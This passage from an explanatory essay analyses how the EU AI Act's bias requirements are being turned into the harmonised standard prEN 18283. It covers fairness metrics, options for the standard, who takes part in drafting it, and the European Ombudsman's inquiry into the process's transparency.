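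The clearest reference to metrics is in Annex IV, which requires providers to include in their technical documentation the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". Meding thinks research on fairness metrics also inspired Article 10(2)(g)'s duty to detect and mitigate bias. But most of that research compares the outputs of systems, whereas Article 10 concerns the data that goes into them. Article 15(4) covers biased outputs, but only for systems that keep learning after they go on the market, where outputs may influence later inputs.

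Meding concludes that the Act does not directly regulate the outputs of most high-risk systems but leaves them to the older discrimination laws. A standard must stay within the Act, so it may not be able to require tests of outputs if the Act requires only tests of data.

This reading seems too narrow. A provider can calculate some metrics from data alone, as with the recruiters' ratings, but it can hardly tell which biases in the data are likely to lead to discrimination without also looking at what the trained system does. Article 9(8) also requires providers to test the system itself, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. As Deman notes, the Act does not explain these terms, so providers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves.

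Deman's broader argument is more convincing. The Act uses the methods of product safety law to regulate bias, which engineers can measure. Discrimination is a legal judgment about a particular outcome, which the Act leaves to existing discrimination law. A system could therefore meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate. For example, even if the provider of a hiring program tested it carefully and reduced every gap it found, a court could still rule against an employer that used the program when a fairer method was available.

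### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity to bring fairness metrics closer to the law. It starts by comparing a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected. In the hiring example, group B makes up 58% of those rejected (68 of 118) and 39% of those selected (32 of 82), a difference of 19 percentage points.

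The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the 200 applicants had applied for two different jobs:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 45 of 75 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Office job | 5 of 25 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

For each job, group B now makes up the same share of rejected applicants as of selected applicants, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arose because more people from B applied for the job that was harder to get.

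This measure is closer to how a court reasons than the other metrics are, since discrimination law compares people in similar situations. It also works without data on who was qualified. But someone still has to decide which conditions are relevant. If the employer had steered people from B towards the office job, comparing applicants job by job would hide the discrimination. Courts can use the measure as consistent evidence, but they still have to judge each case themselves.

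### Three options for a standard

A standard on bias could prescribe a metric and a threshold, list several metrics and require providers to justify their choice, or require only a process. It is not publicly known which option prEN 18283 takes. In June 2025, Davenport was still asking for help with the clause on measures of bias, and the scope that DIN published for the 2026 draft mentions "measures" without naming any. The arguments for and against each option here come from published research, not from records of discussions in WG 3.

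Prescribing a metric and a threshold would give providers the most certainty. A small company could find out before launch whether its system passes, and an authority could repeat the calculation. Providers also could not pick whichever metric made their system look best. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) argues more modestly that criteria based on metrics can help evaluate the risk of discrimination when providers assess a system's conformity.

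Any single fairness metric would be wrong for many systems. If a cancer is more common in men than in women, demographic parity would require a screening program to flag both at the same rate, so it would have to miss cancers in men or flag healthy women.

A threshold can also encourage "levelling down", Mittelstadt's term for closing a gap by making things worse for the group that does better. Suppose the standard required the selection rate for B to be at least 0.8 times the rate for A. The provider in the example could pass by rejecting ten more people from A, without selecting anyone else from B. It could instead lower the pass mark for B alone, but treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic may be direct discrimination.

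**Requiring only a process** avoids these problems. The provider would have to identify the groups at risk, choose its own criteria, test the system and record the results. This fits courts' case-by-case approach and suits systems for which the four counts make little sense, such as text generators that stereotype some groups. A draft from BSI, the UK's national standards body, on managing AI risks offers a precedent. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels.

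A provider that sets its own criteria can set them low, just as it can list a gap between groups as acceptable in its specification. Mittelstadt's example is a skin cancer program that is accurate only for light skin. If the provider declares in advance that accuracy will be low for dark skin, the program performs as expected. An article in Internet Policy Review warns that a bias standard could be too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. A standard that covered only process would risk being too vague.

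**A menu of metrics, with a duty on providers to justify their choice,** would be a compromise between the two. It would let a hospital system and a hiring program use different metrics, as Mittelstadt's examples suggest they should. The duty would add little to what the law requires, because the technical documentation must already state why the provider's performance metrics are appropriate.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public version of this idea. Companies would assess themselves every year and publish several fairness metrics on a dashboard, with filters for protected characteristics. Users would select the fairness criteria that suit the application. A standards body would issue a certificate, and a flag would show whether the body's auditors had checked the company's reports.

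The main objection to a menu is that providers can choose the metric that makes their system look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The provider in the hiring example could advertise equalized odds and omit the ratio of 0.64. A public dashboard would make this harder, but the metrics that Teodorescu and colleagues emphasise do not include predictive parity, so users might not learn that half of the people selected from B were unqualified. The proposal also relies on self-assessment and uses the characteristics protected in US law. Teodorescu and colleagues worry that seven characteristics would require 5,040 scores, but that is the number of orders in which the characteristics can be listed. Seven characteristics form only 127 combinations, although each combination contains several groups to compare.

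A menu still looks like the best of the three options, provided that the standard separates what a provider must report from what it must achieve. For programs that select or reject people, the standard could require providers to report all four metrics for every relevant group. This would take little extra work, because all four are calculated from the same four counts. The provider would choose its target metric before testing and explain which errors do the most harm. An equality body that disagreed with the choice would still have the other figures.

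The counts would often be uncertain, because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Any true positive rate for a hiring program is therefore partly an estimate. A standard that required this rate would also have to require the provider to explain how it made the estimate.

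## Who has a say in the text

The experts in WG 3 choose between these options when they write the text, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC vote to accept or reject the result. A job applicant whom a biased program might turn down is unlikely to belong to either group. She depends mostly on trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, which can influence the draft but cannot vote on it.

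### Comments without votes

| Route | Open to | Influence on the text | Influence on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| National committee | Members of the national standards body | Comments; nominating experts to WG 3 | Helps decide how the country votes |
| Annex III status | Four European organisations | Experts in working groups; comments | An "Opinion" that voters can read but that does not count |
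| Liaison or partner status | Other organisations that JTC 21 works with | Contributions to the technical work | None |
| Task Group on Inclusiveness | Participants in JTC 21 | Proposals on who takes part and how | None |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | Comments on the finished draft | Only if a national committee takes up the comment |

CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, so an organisation that wants to change the outcome of a vote has to persuade several national committees. Suppose a Belgian anti-discrimination organisation wants prEN 18283 to require providers to report selection rates for each group. It could join NBN, the Belgian standards body, and make its case there, but if it succeeded, it would have influenced only one country's vote.

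Joining can also be expensive. According to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024), the leaders of several Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations wrote to the minister of economic affairs asking for NBN's membership fee to be removed as a barrier.

At European level, four organisations have a special status named after Annex III of the EU's regulation on standardisation. They are ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies. CEN-CENELEC's slide deck *Annex III Organizations* (January 2026) lists their rights. They can observe any technical committee and send experts to any working group, where those experts have the same rights as everyone else. During both the enquiry and the Formal Vote, they can comment and submit an Opinion, favourable or not, which every voter sees while the ballot is open.

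In the second half of the same slides, ETUC says it is happy with its automatic access to committees, but it describes the Opinion as "nice to have" with "limited teeth" and rarely uses it. It could try to influence votes through the national bodies, but it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It also calls standards work "pay to play". A company has to comply with standards to sell its products, so it gets a return on the years its engineers spend in meetings, while a trade union gets no such return and needs outside funding.

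ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees, covering subjects from hairdressers' gloves to emergency stop buttons. EU grants pay for part of the work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, for all their standards work and not only AI. The Commission added that ANEC had experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, which would include WG 3, while ECOS seemed mainly to monitor the work.

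Organisations outside Annex III also take part. Equinet (the network of equality bodies) and the children's rights group 5Rights attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC reports that others, such as SaferAI, came as members of national delegations. The meeting drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, so at least 12 of the 34 countries that can vote had no registered participants.

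SBS and ETUC initiated the Task Group on Inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. Representatives of ETUC and ANEC now co-chair it. Its aims, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), include proposing performance indicators for the working groups and collecting suggestions from newcomers to standards. The group can help an equality expert join WG 3, but it does not write the clauses on bias.

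The public enquiry is the easiest route for newcomers because they can comment without joining a national body. But countries set their own consultation periods, and ETUC warns that some may close before the European deadline, so it helps to check the national date before planning a comment on prEN 18283.

The acceleration measures of October 2025 have narrowed these routes. If CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, the Annex III organisations lose their second chance to comment and submit an Opinion. Small drafting groups are to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups then receive for information and final comments. This also favours people who were able to be active from the start. Some experts in JTC 21 raised concerns, which its chair took into account in a plan for applying the measures. ETUC's account does not name the six drafts.

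### Counting the companies

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, according to Euronews (2025).

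The Task Group on Inclusiveness launched its own survey that March. Topics included participants' country, gender and experience, the interests they represented, the time they spent on the work and their knowledge of fundamental rights. Of 195 eligible people, 146 replied. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, which is very different from Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

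Both counts could be right. An independent expert may be a self-employed consultant, whom Corporate Europe Observatory might have counted with the consultancies. The membership may also have changed between them.

ETUC cautions that the survey sample may not be representative, and 49 of the 195 people surveyed did not reply. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, the share of all 195 from outside industry could be anywhere from 38%, if all the non-respondents worked in industry, to 63%, if none did. A 75% response rate is good for a survey, but it isn't high enough to show which side has a narrow majority.

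These figures also cover all of JTC 21, so they don't show who is in WG 3. A headcount also gives equal weight to an engineer who drafts clauses every week and a volunteer who attends twice a year. ETUC's point about funding is therefore stronger evidence of an imbalance than either majority.

### The argument about legitimacy

The Act leaves the detail of Article 10 to standards. Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt argue in Internet Policy Review (July 2025) that this outsources difficult questions of value, including how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. If they are right, the committee's composition matters more than it would if its work were purely technical.

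In the hiring example, legislators did not decide whether the provider must measure, report or reduce the gap between groups A and B. If the standard requires only a record of the provider's reasoning, a private committee has in effect decided that the standard need not limit the gap. Courts can still find discrimination later, but many rejected applicants will never bring a case.

Critics such as Corporate Europe Observatory add that companies, which will have to follow the result, are over-represented among the people who make this decision. Davis and Schmidt do not make this claim. They object that nobody elected the committee, an objection that would apply even if its membership were balanced.

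The argument about open value choices is hard to dispute, and the Ombudsman accepted it, writing that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The claim about companies is weaker because their interests differ. A consultancy that sells bias audits may want strict testing requirements, while a small provider may want clear thresholds because it can't afford lawyers. The Commission also has a point that the work needs engineers who know how these systems are built.

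One remedy would be more detailed laws. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for legislation that leaves standards bodies less room for interpretation. Elected legislators would then decide, but they would face the same difficulty as the courts, which have never fixed a general figure for unlawful disadvantage. A detailed law could at least settle what providers must measure and disclose. Davis and Schmidt themselves concede that it is easier to criticise the delegation than to find an alternative within the EU's chosen approach.

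The Commission's main reply is that it controls the process from outside. In a January 2025 draft of its revised request for standards, it told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. The two bodies must also report every six months on how they have enabled affected groups to take part. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fit together.

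The criteria for the final review could affect the bias standard considerably. A harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. Letting each provider decide which gaps between groups are "unwanted" seems to leave room for arbitrary choices, and defining when a gap amounts to discrimination may count as interpreting the law. A requirement to calculate and report specified metrics would avoid both problems more easily.

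The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If two versions of prEN 18283 both satisfied Article 10, and one demanded much more testing than the other, the standards bodies would still choose between them. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully meet the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Such an objection probably wouldn't help someone who merely preferred the stricter version.

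The other response is to bring in more expertise. In January 2026, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed an agreement to cooperate with CEN and CENELEC in JTC 21. FRA can join discussions, submit contributions and advise on fundamental rights. The agreement runs for an initial three years with annual reviews, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026).

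FRA can help with the questions engineers are least prepared to answer, such as whether a company's specification can justify a gap between groups. The agreement came half a year after the outline of the bias standard, but early enough that FRA could have influenced the March working draft. Neither organisation has announced what, if anything, FRA contributed to prEN 18283, and the agreement does not give FRA a vote.

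### Public comments on the draft

In spring 2026, ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigating bias. This is the only position on prEN 18283 from any of these organisations that has become public, and only in summary. No full set of comments on the draft from ETUC, ANEC or Equinet appears to be public.

In October 2025 ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights, and a case study on financial services that touched on preventing bias. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to prepare comments on two of WG 2's drafts, one of them on quality management. These sources don't show what either organisation thinks of the clauses on bias.

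Confidentiality probably explains much of this silence. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not be available outside the bodies cooperating in the work, and an expert could hardly publish a detailed critique of a clause without revealing its contents.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory challenged this secrecy. It sent the Commission written questions before publishing its report, and the European Commission (2025) answered on 8 January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. In May the group asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of WG 2. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In August the Commission answered the request, saying it did not hold the documents.

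The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These rules would require publishing minutes, working documents, experts' affiliations and consultants' clients.

European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions and a list of documents to inspect. She doubted that the Commission could disclaim responsibility. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice had required the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court had ruled that such standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

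In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission said that Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted it incompletely. It accepted that it had to monitor the drafting and assess the result, but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Commission concluded that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, and said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission may be right about the law, but its position means that the public gains its strongest right to see a standard when it is too late to influence the text.

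The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that develop AI, and the committee would lose their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

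Anjinho was satisfied with much of the reply but not with the part on transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June in a letter signed on 30 April and published on 13 May (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She also noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

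The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully and was trying to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to get those bodies to be more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later.

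The suggestions came after prEN 18283 had gone on sale and do not bind CEN and CENELEC, whose conduct was outside the inquiry. The suggestions could still affect how the drafters deal with the comments from the enquiry. If CEN and CENELEC published the comments and their answers, an equality body whose proposal they rejected could at least find out why.
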